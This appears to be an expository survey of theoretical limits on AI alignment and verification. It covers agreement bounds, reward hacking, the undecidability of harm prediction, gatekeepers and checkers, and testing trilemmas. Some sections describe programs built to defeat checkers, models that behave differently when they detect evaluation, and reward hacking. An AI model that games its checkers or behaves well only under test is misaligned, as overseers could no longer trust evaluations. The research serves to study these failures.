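The factor N² is harder to defend than the factor M. In Nayebi's model every message reaches all the agents, so in the proof's example each agent could announce its number once and everyone could add them up. That takes about M × N × log₂(1/ε) bits, or under five hours per person in the large project instead of 23 years. Without broadcasting, the agents could send their numbers to a coordinator who returns the total. The factor N² therefore seems to come from having every pair of agents talk separately, rather than from a minimum that applies to every method. Both alternatives still require the factor M, because unrelated objectives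 each need their own numbers.

Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable. This follows from the formula only if the list of values is enormous, because the formula grows only in proportion to M, the number of objectives. If 40 yes-or-no features describe a situation, there are about a trillion possible situations, and a separate objective for each would require two agents to exchange about 15 trillion bits. But if a thousand objectives are all weighted averages of the same ten concerns, with known weights, agreeing on the ten is enough to agree on all thousand. Whether human values are more like the first case or the second is an empirical question.

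### Algorithms that reach agreement

Nayebi also gives an algorithm, to show that agreement is possible at all. It takes the objectives one at a time. The agents announce their current estimates in an order that carries each message to everyone. As long as they disagree, at least one agent learns something new within a number of messages proportional to N. Each agent can rule out states at most D times, so after at most about N²D messages the agents can construct a common prior. They then use it to continue as in Aaronson's method until their estimates are within ε. The total number of messages is at most proportional to

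MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

The high powers in the second term come partly from dividing the acceptable failure probability among all the objectives and pairs of agents. The bound stays the same if the agents round every estimate they send to "low", "medium" or "high".

The upper and lower bounds are close only for certain methods and large D, though Nayebi describes them as closely matching. For the small project with 1,000 states and δ = 0.1, the formula gives over four billion messages, while the general lower bound is about 160 bits. The bounds are much closer for methods that first construct a common prior in a particular way and in which no single bit changes the likelihoods by more than a fixed factor. For these methods, the lower bound rises to about MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)). If the small project had a trillion states and a prior distance of 0.1, this lower bound would be about 5 trillion bits,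 and the algorithm would use about 50 trillion messages.

The number of states, D, matters here because the agents have to construct a common prior. Aaronson's agents already have one, so the amount they must communicate doesn't depend on D. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) extends bounds like Aaronson's, which depend only on the required precision, to estimates of several quantities at once.

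These algorithms assume perfect reasoning and noiseless messages. Nayebi also studies agents with limited computation. They can only score a given state and sample from each other's priors, and their messages contain a little random noise. Asking a person may take longer than asking an AI system. These agents still reach agreement, but the time bound is exponential in D and N.

Sharing a prior doesn't make this bound practical. In Nayebi's example, two agents have a common prior and one objective, and the standard is very loose (ε = δ = 1/2), but the agents must be hard for an observer to tell from perfect reasoners. The bound on the number of steps has about 19 trillion digits. It guarantees that one algorithm will finish within the bound, but doesn't show that every method is slow. Most developers have no reason to require that their raters and models pass for perfect reasoners.

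### Rare states and reward hacking

Nayebi proves a lower bound for methods that rely on sampling. For some pairs of agents whose priors are a distance ν apart, any such method must draw about 1/ν samples before the first message. If the priors differ only over a state with a probability of one in a million, 100,000 samples miss that state 90 per cent of the time, and a million samples miss it 37 per cent of the time. Nayebi then chooses priors whose distance shrinks exponentially as D grows, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially.

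Nayebi concludes from this that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. People can judge only a limited number of cases, so a learned reward function will have little or no training on some rare, very bad ones.

The agreement criterion is insensitive to such rare states. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, a state with a probability of one in a million can change an expected score by at most one in a million. Agents with a tolerance of 0.1 can therefore meet the criterion without seeing that state. The state matters if a disaster there is a million times as bad as an ordinary mistake. On a scale from 0 to 1 that fits both, an ordinary mistake counts as one millionth, so a tolerance of a tenth of an ordinary mistake becomes 0.0000001. Nayebi notes that the model can represent rare events, and asks whether agreeing on specific measures of risk would take less communication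 than agreeing on averages.

The sampling theorem also doesn't model policy training. An error in the proxy leads to reward hacking only if training exploits it, though training can exploit errors even on very rare answers, as in the example with heavy-tailed scores. The theorem therefore supports the claim that judging a limited random sample of cases cannot rule out reward hacking, but not the stronger claim that reward hacking is inevitable.

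Nayebi's advice follows from this weaker claim. Oversight should concentrate on the states where failure would be most serious, set a separate tolerance and failure probability for each group of these states, and include deliberate searches for failures. Suppose one question in 100,000 to a medical assistant is about an overdose. A random sample of 10,000 questions will probably contain none, but a developer can write 500 overdose questions in an afternoon. Writing test questions works for dangers that someone has thought of. Deliberate searches may find others, though how much confidence a finite number of tests can give is a separate problem.

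### What the bound leaves open

The lower bound holds even if agents only need to agree approximately and may occasionally fail. It is a worst-case result, so some objectives and private knowledge require this much communication, but typical ones may need less. Agents who start with the same prior and the same information already agree and don't need to communicate.

The theorem therefore rules out a method that guarantees agreement on any long list of unrelated objectives with an amount of communication that doesn't grow with the list. Agreement on a short list remains feasible. Nayebi recommends reducing the number of objectives, delegating some of them, or introducing them gradually. A coding assistant, for example, might need agreement on whether its code works, whether the code is secure, and whether the assistant stayed within its permissions. In a companion paper, Nayebi also proposes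 a small set of objectives for corrigibility, the property of not resisting correction or shutdown.

Someone still has to choose the short list, and people may disagree about what belongs on it. Nayebi suggests starting from values that are already widely shared. This reduces the communication needed to agree, but it leaves out the contested questions that make combining people's preferences difficult.

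### Agreement and what developers attempt

Nayebi maps the model onto preference training by treating ratings, comparisons and safety flags as messages, and a consistent reward model as the agreement they produce. But raters usually judge answers separately and don't revise their views after seeing each other's. The reward model is a compromise between those views, as discussed in the previous section, and developers can fit it while the raters still disagree. This takes far less communication than full agreement would, but it also achieves less.

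An assistant's single estimate can be close to everyone's only if people's estimates are also close to one another. If it is within 0.1 of Ann's and within 0.1 of Ben's, theirs are within 0.2 of each other. An assistant that predicts each user's judgement separately doesn't need people to agree, but then there is no longer one objective on which everybody agrees.

The model also represents disagreement as a difference in beliefs. All agents share the objective f and differ only in what they know or assume about the state of the world. The doctor and the pharmacist fit this description, since both care whether the answer is safe. Ann, Ben and Cara, whose rankings of three answers form a cycle, may know the same facts and simply want different things. To include them, one would have to assume that there is a fact about which answer is best and that each of them has incomplete evidence about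 it. Honest discussion would then eventually lead them to agree. But people who disagree about abortion or assisted dying often understand each other's arguments well and still don't converge.

People can also agree on a wrong answer. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) separates the question of whether people can agree on an estimate from the question of when that estimate is approximately correct. If all the raters and the assistant share a mistaken belief about a drug, they satisfy Nayebi's criterion without exchanging any messages.

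Finally, an AI system can share people's estimates and still act against them. Nayebi points out that the objective can indicate which action is best, so agents can agree on what to do as well as on how good the outcomes are. But the criterion doesn't require the system to take that action, and the model assumes that agents report their estimates honestly. Nayebi regards strategic misreporting as one of the complications that would make alignment harder than the bounds suggest.

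## Predicting whether a program will do harm

Even if people agreed on what counts as harm, a developer would need to know whether a particular system will cause it. An AI system is a computer program, so a developer could try to inspect it before running it and block it if it is dangerous. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no inspection method can do this correctly for every program. The proof builds on a 1936 result about whether programs stop running.

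### The halting problem

The halting problem is to find a method that determines, correctly and in finite time, whether any given program would stop on any given input. The answer is easy to see for some programs, such as one that counts to ten and then ends or one that repeats the same instruction forever. But Alan Turing proved that no method works for every program and input, and Alonzo Church independently reached an equivalent result. Computer scientists therefore call the halting problem undecidable.

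A program is text, so it can be the input to another program or to itself. Suppose a program D could solve the halting problem. We could then write a program G that takes the text of any program and uses D to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. If D outputs yes, G loops forever, and if D outputs no, G stops. When we run G on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what D predicts, so D cannot exist.

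Running a program until it stops shows that it halts, but watching it run for a year shows only that it didn't stop within that year.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues divide the task of containing a dangerous AI into two functions. Harm(R, D) returns "true" if running program R on input D would harm people, and "false" otherwise. Control(R, D) prevents R from running if Harm returns "true" and lets it run if not.

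For any program T and input I, we can build a program called HaltHarm that first runs T on I, sealed off from the outside world so that this step can't hurt anyone. If T stops, HaltHarm then carries out an operation that harms people. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches that operation.

HaltHarm is therefore harmful exactly when T stops on I. Anyone with a perfect harm predictor could find out whether T stops on I by applying it to HaltHarm. Since no method solves the halting problem, no perfect harm predictor exists.

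| Computation that HaltHarm runs first | Does it stop? | Is HaltHarm harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| Count to ten | Yes | Yes |
| Repeat one instruction without end | No | No |
| Look for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop on finding one | Unknown | Unknown |

The last row adapts an example from *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026). Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody knows of a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved the conjecture. The program is only a few lines long and easy to read, yet nobody can tell whether it would ever do harm.

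To apply this result to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the brightest people, can run any program it receives as input, and that its language includes at least one operation that harms people. They conclude that no algorithm can contain every such machine in every situation. Because the machine can run any input program, focusing on a single AI system doesn't avoid the problem. HaltHarm is a single program, and whether it is harmful depends only on the T and I it receives.

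*Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a 2016 preprint by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, already contained the same proof, and its abstract described containment as impossible in principle. The 2021 abstract describes only "total containment" as impossible. Directly after the proof, the 2021 article adds that computer scientists have made progress on other undecidable problems by accepting approximate solutions, so the best case is an error rate "arbitrarily small, yet positive".

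### Rice's theorem

The construction behind HaltHarm works for many questions besides harm. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. It is semantic if it depends only on what a program computes, so two programs that give the same output for every input either both have it or both lack it. Answering "Paris" when asked for the capital of France is a semantic property, but having fewer than 100 lines is not, because a programmer can add blank lines without changing any output.

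The theorem holds because a method for detecting any non-trivial semantic property would also solve the halting problem. Suppose a program that never outputs anything lacks the property, and let Q be a program that has it. For any program T and input I, consider a new program that runs T on I without producing output and then behaves exactly like Q. If T stops, the new program computes the same thing as Q and has the property. If T never stops, the new program never outputs anything and lacks the property. Detecting the property would therefore reveal whether T stops. If the silent program has the property, the same argument works with a Q that lacks it.

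Rice's theorem applies only to properties that are both nontrivial and semantic. Alfonseca and colleagues leave out the word "semantic" when they state the theorem, then use the theorem to argue that people may be unable to tell whether a machine is superintelligent. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that intelligence probably isn't a semantic property because it depends partly on speed. People would have thought ChatGPT less intelligent if it had given the same answers but taken a year over each one. Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties that depend on running time, so if Fox is right, it can't settle whether intelligence is decidable.

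Fox also points out that a property can be undecidable without being semantic. For example, no algorithm can always tell whether a program has an even number of lines and stops on every input. If one could, anyone could add a blank line to a program with an odd number of lines and use the algorithm to find out whether it stops on every input, which is a version of the halting problem. Fox concludes that deciding whether an arbitrary machine is intelligent, contained or moral is not necessarily impossible. This doesn't affect the proof about harm by Alfonseca and colleagues, which derives the undecidability of harm directly from the halting problem, without Rice's theorem.

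### How much the proof demands

The proof's requirements for the checker are strict on two of the three scope questions. The checker must give an answer for every program, including ones like HaltHarm that nobody would write for a practical purpose. It must also block every harmful program and allow every harmless one.

The proof holds even if the checker can read the whole program and run for any finite time before answering. A faster computer therefore doesn't help. The checker also isn't missing any information that a second source could supply, unlike the receiver on Shannon's noisy channel.

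Allowing random errors doesn't avoid the impossibility either. Pérez-Acle shows that anyone could convert a randomized checker with at least a two-thirds chance of being right about each program into one that is always right, so the checker has to be allowed to fail on some programs altogether.

The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but a developer can still write a particular program and prove that it is harmless on every input. Alfonseca and colleagues mention the busy beaver problem, which is to find the simple machine of a given size that writes the most symbols before stopping. No single method solves it for every size. For machines with five internal states, the record in 2021 was 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 machines remained unresolved. In 2024, the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled the remaining cases and proved that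 no five-state machine can beat the record.

A second way around the theorem is to reject every program the checker can't show to be harmless. A checker is sound if it never approves a harmful program and complete if it never rejects a harmless one. Either property is easy to get alone, by rejecting everything or approving everything, but the theorem rules out a checker that always answers and has both. A sound checker can still approve many useful programs, and its only errors are rejections of harmless ones. The "positive error rate" that Alfonseca and colleagues describe therefore need not include any approvals of harmful programs.

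A third way is to block the harmful operation itself while the program runs. A monitor between HaltHarm and the outside world can let the program run T for any length of time, then block the harmful operation if T stops and HaltHarm attempts it. This requires no prediction, but the monitor has to recognise the operation. That is easy if the operation is opening a safe, and much harder if it is a series of payments that are each harmless but together ruin somebody.

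### Whether verifiable programs are useful enough

Alfonseca and colleagues reply to the first two of these proposals. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software meets its specification, works only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. They argue that a superintelligence must be able to run any computation, with powerful sensors and the state of the world as input, to address problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change. Restricting it to programs that people can verify would make it useless for these problems.

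But a computer that can run any program can still be restricted to approved ones. An ordinary laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, yet its owner can allow only software from a trusted list. Research on epidemics also doesn't seem to need computations of unlimited length. A program that searches for a vaccine is useful only if it finishes in time, so a developer can set a time limit without losing much.

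In many useful programs, the complicated part is separate from the part that could do harm. Suppose a program simulates how drugs bind to a protein and can only write numbers to a file. An engineer doesn't need to predict any of the simulation to be sure that the program won't send anything over a network. Alfonseca and colleagues write that a harm predictor would have to simulate the program it checks, but it wouldn't have to in a case like this.

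The numbers in the file could still be dangerous if they lead a company to make a toxic drug. Their reply is stronger here, because what the system does to the world depends on far more than its code. But the obstacle is then a lack of knowledge about toxicology. A company can learn more by testing the drug on cells and animals, whereas no experiment could overcome undecidability.

Alfonseca and colleagues also note that people run billions of programs without proof that they are safe. Nobody has proved that opening a phone app won't start a nuclear war, yet people are confident that it won't. The researchers doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, whose behaviour could change as it learns. This worry is most serious when a system chooses its own programs and has a reason to get them past the checker, since it might choose exactly those that the checker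 can't judge.

### Systems built to halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, consider a judge function that takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. By Rice's theorem, no verifier can tell for every AI model whether all its outputs would pass. Melo and colleagues argue that developers should instead build systems only from a finite set of components and operations with proven properties. These can still be combined into infinitely many systems.

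Neural networks suit this approach because one pass through a finite stack of layers takes a fixed number of additions, multiplications and simple functions, so it always stops. If the input has a fixed length of L bits, a checker can try all 2^L inputs and apply the judge to each output, which makes alignment decidable. But an input of 100 bits, about a dozen letters of text, has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible values, and checking them all at a billion per second would take 40 trillion years. Melo and colleagues mention a more efficient method that goes through the regions in which the network behaves linearly instead of the individual inputs.

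Melo and colleagues also propose a less demanding alternative, a filter that runs the judge on each output and replaces any that fails with a standard output the judge accepts, such as a refusal. Every output of the combined system then passes the judge, without anyone having to verify the network. The filter requires extra computation and blocks some useful answers. They regard defining the judge as the main practical difficulty. The judge is a formal version of the true objective, which is hard to specify for the reasons given in earlier sections.

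Combining parts proven to have a property also requires a proof that the combination preserves it. Stopping is easy to preserve, because a program that runs two steps in sequence stops if both of them do, but harmlessness is harder. Reading a private file may be harmless, and so may publishing whatever text arrives, but a system that passes the file from the first step to the second leaks it.

Loops can remove the guarantee that a system stops. A language model writes until it produces an end marker, and nothing ensures that it ever does, so developers cap the length of its answer. An agent, which calls a model repeatedly to carry out a task, adds a second loop. Melo and colleagues point out that the agent might then run forever, and that a judge of single answers doesn't cover what the agent does over many steps. They suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after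 a set number of steps. That number should be practical, on the order of 2⁸⁰ rather than 2^1,000,000. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would reach 2⁸⁰ in two weeks.

Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a system that always stops isn't necessarily aligned. A developer could use the same design to build a system that provably misbehaves. The design makes it possible in principle to determine whether a system will do harm, but doing so may still take too long.

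### Finite computers and systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that this solution is too narrow for AGI, an AI with general rather than specialised abilities. He agrees that a checker can settle any question about one fixed, finite system by exhaustive search, but argues that the difficulty returns when a certificate has to hold for all finite systems at once. He derives this from Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure.

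When HaltHarm runs on a computer with one gigabyte of memory, T either stops, repeats itself or runs out of memory, so a checker with enough time could work out whether the harmful operation ever happens. If T runs out of memory, it might still finish on a larger computer. HaltHarm is safe on every finite computer only if T never stops, so a method for certifying programs on all finite computers would solve the halting problem.

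A developer who knows which computer a system will run on needs a certificate only for that computer. The wider guarantee matters if the system can acquire more hardware or move elsewhere. Even the certificate for one computer may be infeasible in practice, because a program that uses only 300 bits of memory can be in 2³⁰⁰ states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Gumbau Mezquita also considers systems that modify themselves, with a fixed rule turning each version into the next. He proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the update changes it from safe to unsafe or from unsafe to safe. The proof assumes that the new version's behaviour depends only on the old version's behaviour, that at least one safe program becomes unsafe, and that a program that computes nothing counts as unsafe both before and after the update. Under these assumptions,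 "the update leaves safety unchanged" is a non-trivial semantic property, so Rice's theorem applies.

Calling a program "unsafe" when it does nothing is odd if safety means never doing harm, but the proof works just as well if such a program counts as safe.

Gumbau Mezquita's theorem doesn't support his conclusion that no algorithm can decide whether a program's next version will be safe, even when someone knows the current version is safe. In his example, a program counts as safe if it gives an output for every input, and the update removes the outputs for all inputs but one. The update therefore makes every safe program unsafe, so anyone who knows the current version is safe also knows the next one isn't. The only undecidable part is whether the current version is safe.

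His conclusion does hold for some other updates. For example, an assistant might only write harmless messages until an update makes it carry out a harmful command wherever it would have written the word "tomorrow". The new version is safe only if the old one would never write "tomorrow", and no algorithm can decide that for every program.

A developer can, however, choose to accept only updates that come with a proof that the new version is safe, rather than judge every possible update. Gumbau Mezquita grants that a checker can certify each new version separately. He warns that a system that keeps running during the check acts for a while without a certificate, so it would have to pause. He also concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. This last conclusion applies to a verifier that has to handle any update, but not to one that can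 refuse updates.

### What a gatekeeper can confirm

Pérez-Acle studies a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides whether each one may run. A program must never open a safe, must produce the same public report whichever of two secret memos it received, and must eventually answer every customer. The gatekeeper may take unlimited time, but it has to back every verdict with evidence that a machine can check in a finite number of steps.

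If a program opens the safe, the number of the step at which it does so is evidence that a machine can check by running the program up to that step. The gatekeeper can therefore eventually confirm every violation. It can't confirm every case of compliance, because evidence that HaltHarm never opens the safe would also be evidence that T never stops, and no system of checkable evidence covers every T that never stops.

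The gatekeeper can't confirm every confidentiality violation either. Suppose the program publishes a line after reading one memo and nothing yet after reading the other. It may be leaking information, or the second run may only be slower. If the program must answer every customer, a finite record can't confirm that it does, because the record covers only finitely many customers. It also can't confirm that a customer who is still waiting will never get an answer.

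Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can confirm every program that satisfies a rule about visible behaviour exactly when two conditions hold: a finite record of each program's behaviour is enough to show that it complies, and an algorithm can list the records that show this. People who write rules for AI systems could use this result to choose rules that can be confirmed. No finite record can confirm "never acts without authorisation", because that rule covers everything a program will ever do. "Publishes a signed statement before its first action" is easier to confirm, because nothing the program does after publishing the statement can change whether it complied.

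He also shows how to construct a harmless program that a given sound checker will never approve. The program searches for evidence that the checker would accept as proof that the program is harmless, and opens the safe if it finds any. If the checker approved the program, the program would open the safe, and the checker would not be sound. A sound checker therefore never approves the program, so it never opens the safe. The program is only slightly longer than the checker.

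### Checking under a time limit

The problem becomes decidable if programs may run only for a fixed number of steps, T. To find out whether a program opens the safe within T steps, the gatekeeper can run it for T steps in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the outside world.

A gatekeeper would save a lot of computing if it could get the same answer faster by reading the code instead of running it. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can do this for every program. For any checker, he constructs a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, then opens the safe if the checker approves and does nothing if it refuses. The checker is therefore wrong whenever it answers early enough for the program to act within its T steps. Assuming that programs can simulate one another efficiently, a checker that is always right must take about as long as the time limit on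 that program.

In the worst case, checking a program that may run for an hour takes about an hour, as long as running it in the sandbox. A checker that is faster on every program must sometimes be wrong or decline to answer. A checker that is always right about programs with m bits of memory needs roughly m bits or more itself, and on some programs it needs a number of steps proportional to 2^m. Melo and colleagues similarly write that verifying one computer takes a much bigger one, which would need a still bigger one to verify it.

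### Random programs and hostile ones

These are worst-case results, so Pérez-Acle also ran simulations to see how often ordinary programs are unsafe. He generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple machine, 200,000 at each of 11 lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6 per cent were unsafe. He then measured how many of the unsafe ones a short test run would wrongly permit.

| Steps in the test run | Unsafe programs of 24 instructions that passed |
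|---|---|
| 8 | 30.2% |
| 16 | 2.9% |
| 32 | 0.2% |

Tests of 64 steps missed two programs in the whole collection, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. Unsafe programs typically opened the safe between the second and sixth steps. These figures exclude programs that Pérez-Acle couldn't classify with certainty, and he notes that a different way of sampling programs would give different rates.

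For confidentiality, tests of 64 steps or more still rejected between 0.03 and 0.37 per cent of the programs that followed the rule. Both runs of these programs publish the same endless sequence but at different speeds, so one has published more than the other no matter when the test ends.

The results were very different for programs written to defeat a checker. Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers on programs of the kind described above, each built around the checker it faced, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the checker that ran the program for the whole time limit was right every time. The other seven were always wrong, including one that ran the program for half the limit, one that searched the code for the forbidden operation, and one that tossed a coin. The hostile programs were only a few hundred characters long, whatever the time limit.

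Which result matters more for AI depends on who writes the programs and why. A model that writes code to please its users is probably more like the random generator than the hostile one, although its programs are much longer. A model that has learned how the checker works, and has learned to seek its approval, is closer to the hostile generator. Ball and colleagues (2026) prove limits on filters that are weaker than the model they guard.

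Pérez-Acle's hostile programs also have to run the checker, so this construction fails if they can't access its code or don't have enough time to run it. Keeping the checker secret doesn't make it correct, though, since a program can still do harm in ways the checker misses by accident.

### Between what must and what may be admitted

A gatekeeper usually doesn't have to admit every safe program. Pérez-Acle distinguishes the programs that it must admit from the larger set that it may admit. The gatekeeper can work without error if a checkable list contains everything in the first set and nothing outside the second. For example, if a company needs only programs that look up a number and return it, the gatekeeper can recognise these by their form and refuse everything else. But if it has to admit every safe program, the two sets are the same and no such list exists.

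Pérez-Acle gives examples of mechanisms already in use that work in this way or change the question.

| Mechanism | What it does | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel verifier (eBPF) | Admits an extension to the core of an operating system only if it can prove the extension safe | Some safe extensions |
| Computation budget (Ethereum's "gas") | Caps the amount of computation in each transaction | Programs that need longer, and any quick way to be always right |
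| Proof-carrying code | Admits a program that arrives with a proof, after checking the proof | Safe programs without a proof |
| Runtime monitor | Blocks the forbidden operation when a program attempts it | A verdict before the program runs |

How useful a conservative checker is depends on the programs it checks. Pérez-Acle examined every program of up to four instructions on a version of his simple machine. Sound methods correctly decided whether a program was safe in 98.2 per cent of cases, but they decided confidentiality for only 42.6 per cent of the programs he could classify. In another experiment, he used a very crude rule that admitted only systems containing no forbidden operation. It admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe systems with three states, but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. A more sophisticated checker would do better.

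Proof-carrying code also avoids a regress that Gumbau Mezquita describes in using one AI to supervise another. He argues that a supervisor capable of judging a general AI must itself be a general AI, which then needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. This is true of a supervisor that has to work out unaided what any system will do. But a proof checker can be a short, fixed program, because whoever wrote the code has already done the difficult work of finding the proof. The code and proof could come from a very capable AI that nobody trusts, since an invalid proof would fail the check.

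A checker that approves only programs it can prove safe would still reject some safe ones. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic and can be listed by a computer leaves some true statements unprovable. If Goldbach's conjecture is one of these for the checker's axioms, the program that searches for a counterexample is harmless, but the checker can never prove it safe. A company would lose nothing by doing without that program. A conservative checker becomes a serious handicap only if nobody can prove the safety of the programs people most want, as Alfonseca and colleagues expect for a superintelligence.

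The proof also guarantees only the statement it proves. Kernel verifiers and Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper deal with events that a programmer can define exactly, such as opening the safe. Nobody has an equally exact definition of harm to people. A medical AI assistant might come with a proof that it never sends a prescription without a doctor's signature, but the doctor could still sign a bad one on the assistant's advice.

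## Certifying a system from a finite number of tests

Developers can rarely prove how a large neural network will behave, so they run it on test cases and judge it by the results. In the preprint *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that such testing cannot provide a full guarantee. She claims that if alignment means behaving well on an unlimited range of inputs, no checking procedure can be sound, complete and fast at once. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

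### Two classifiers and nine inputs

Agarwal's example is a family of classifiers that take a number between 0 and 1. Each outputs 1 if the number is above its threshold and 0 otherwise. A classifier counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95 per cent of the range, so a threshold of 0.04 is aligned and a threshold of 0.06 is not.

Suppose a tester tries the inputs 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9. Both classifiers output 1 every time, so the tester has to give them the same verdict. Approving both would be unsound, so a sound tester rejects both. It also rejects every other aligned classifier, because all thresholds from 0 to 0.05 produce the same nine answers.

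Any n inputs leave a gap of width at least 1/(n + 1). If the border between aligned and misaligned thresholds lies in the middle of that gap, a sound tester wrongly rejects every threshold in the aligned half of the gap.

This bound depends on the tester not testing the border. In the example, the tester knows that the border is 0.05 and can try that input. A classifier outputs 1 there exactly when its threshold is below 0.05, so this one test distinguishes a threshold of 0.04 from one of 0.06. The test rejects only one aligned classifier, the one with a threshold of exactly 0.05. Nobody knows of such inputs for a large language model, so the argument is stronger there.

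### Reading the threshold

Agarwal defines a checker as a procedure that receives the whole system, including its parameters. But her proof assumes that a checker must reach the same verdict on any two systems that give identical answers to its queries. A checker with access to the parameters can tell such systems apart by reading the threshold and comparing it with 0.05, which makes it sound, complete and fast for this family of classifiers. The proof therefore covers only testers that have access to nothing but inputs and outputs.

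A second theorem in the same preprint extends the trilemma to checkers that read parameters. Many neural networks consist of units called ReLUs, which are either on, passing a positive number through unchanged, or off, replacing a negative number with zero. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is linear and easy to analyse, but the number of patterns can double with each added unit. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so most computer scientists believe no fast method can do it in every case. For architectures that can run any program, the undecidability results of the previous section apply instead.

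Agarwal describes the two barriers as independent, so the limit on testing would remain even if someone found a fast method for NP-complete problems. This holds only for testers who can't read the system's parameters, because a checker that can read them can prove properties of infinitely many inputs without trying any.

In her own experiment, for example, she trained a small network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1. She applied interval bound propagation, which starts with a range for each input and calculates the range of every unit in turn, ending with the output. The method certified a box that covers 49 per cent of the region and contains more inputs than any tester could try. It was inconclusive for larger boxes, and for the whole region it could guarantee only an output of at least 0.0002.

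Agarwal attributes this failure to her theorem about testing, but the method has a simpler weakness. Suppose two units both equal x, which lies between 0.5 and 1, and the output is 1 plus the first unit minus the second. The output is always 1, but interval arithmetic treats the units as unrelated, so it guarantees only that the output is at least 0.5. Splitting the range of x in half raises this bound to 0.75, and further splitting raises it more. With many inputs, splitting soon produces too many combinations of subranges to check.

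An exact check of Agarwal's network would have been easy, since its 32 units divide the input plane into at most 529 pieces and the network is linear on each. The check might also have found a real violation, because the network classified only 95 per cent of a grid of points correctly.

The trilemma therefore rules out a fast method that inspects a model's internals and is right about every network. It leaves open how many useful networks a fast, sound method could certify.

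### Keeping two of the three properties

Agarwal shows that a checker can have any two of the properties.

| Properties kept | Method | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Exact solvers such as Reluplex and Marabou, for simple rules on a bounded range of inputs | Speed, since the worst cases take exponential time |
| Sound and fast | Interval bound propagation and its refinements | Some safe systems, and all inputs outside the chosen region |
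| Complete and fast | Approving everything | Any protection against bad systems |

She considers exact solvers practical for components of moderate size, such as embedded controllers. She puts preference training, benchmarks and attempts to provoke failures in the last row, because they approve any system that scores well enough on a proxy. A good system with a poor score fails, so these methods are complete only with respect to the proxy.

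Agarwal asks developers to state which property a safety claim gives up, what it covers and what it leaves out. OpenAI reported, for example, that GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. That figure applies only to an internal set of test prompts and does not limit how the model may behave on others.

### Systems that behave alike under test

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies systems that can pick up clues about whether they are being tested. The theorem assumes that evaluators observe behaviour in only finitely many situations, and that two systems behave identically in all of these but differently elsewhere. No behavioural test in those situations can tell the two systems apart, however often the evaluators repeat it. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, because identical behaviour produces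 identical data.

A simulation shows how large the hidden difference can be. An agent crosses a grid containing lethal lava, and in every test layout visible guardrails surround the bridge. One agent always avoids the lava. The other avoids it when there are many guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Over 100,000 episodes under test conditions, the first agent failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the second 0.008 per cent. When only half the layouts had guardrails, the rates were 0.024 and 48.4 per cent.

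The second agent fails in nearly all layouts without guardrails, so a handful of tests in those layouts would reveal the problem, while more tests with guardrails never would. In practice, it is hard to know which clue to remove. The agent only needs a habit that depends on the guardrails, so the problem can arise without any intention to deceive.

Santos-Grueiro then built a model of this kind from Llama-3.2-3B, using about 1,500 training examples. Santos-Grueiro trained it to output the label "refuse" when its instructions announced an evaluation and "comply" when they announced deployment. It was right every time on new prompts with the original instructions. With reworded instructions, it gave the right label in only 15.9 per cent of 2,880 cases and no valid label in two thirds. The model had learned particular wording rather than a general ability to recognise tests. The experiment shows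 that such models can exist, but not that ordinary training produces them, because the switch was trained deliberately.

The paper also shows that the less a system's observations reveal about whether it is in a test, the less its behaviour can differ between tests and real use. Suppose both are equally common, and the best possible guesser, seeing everything the system sees, identifies them correctly 55 per cent of the time. Then no behaviour can be more than 10 percentage points more common in one than in the other. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 points would require tests so realistic that the guesser is right at most 50.05 per cent of the time.

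Another way out is to record the model's internal activity as well as its answers. Two systems that give the same answers may compute them differently, and an evaluator might use these recordings to tell them apart. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that current interpretability tools are good enough to provide guarantees.

### What a clean set of tests supports

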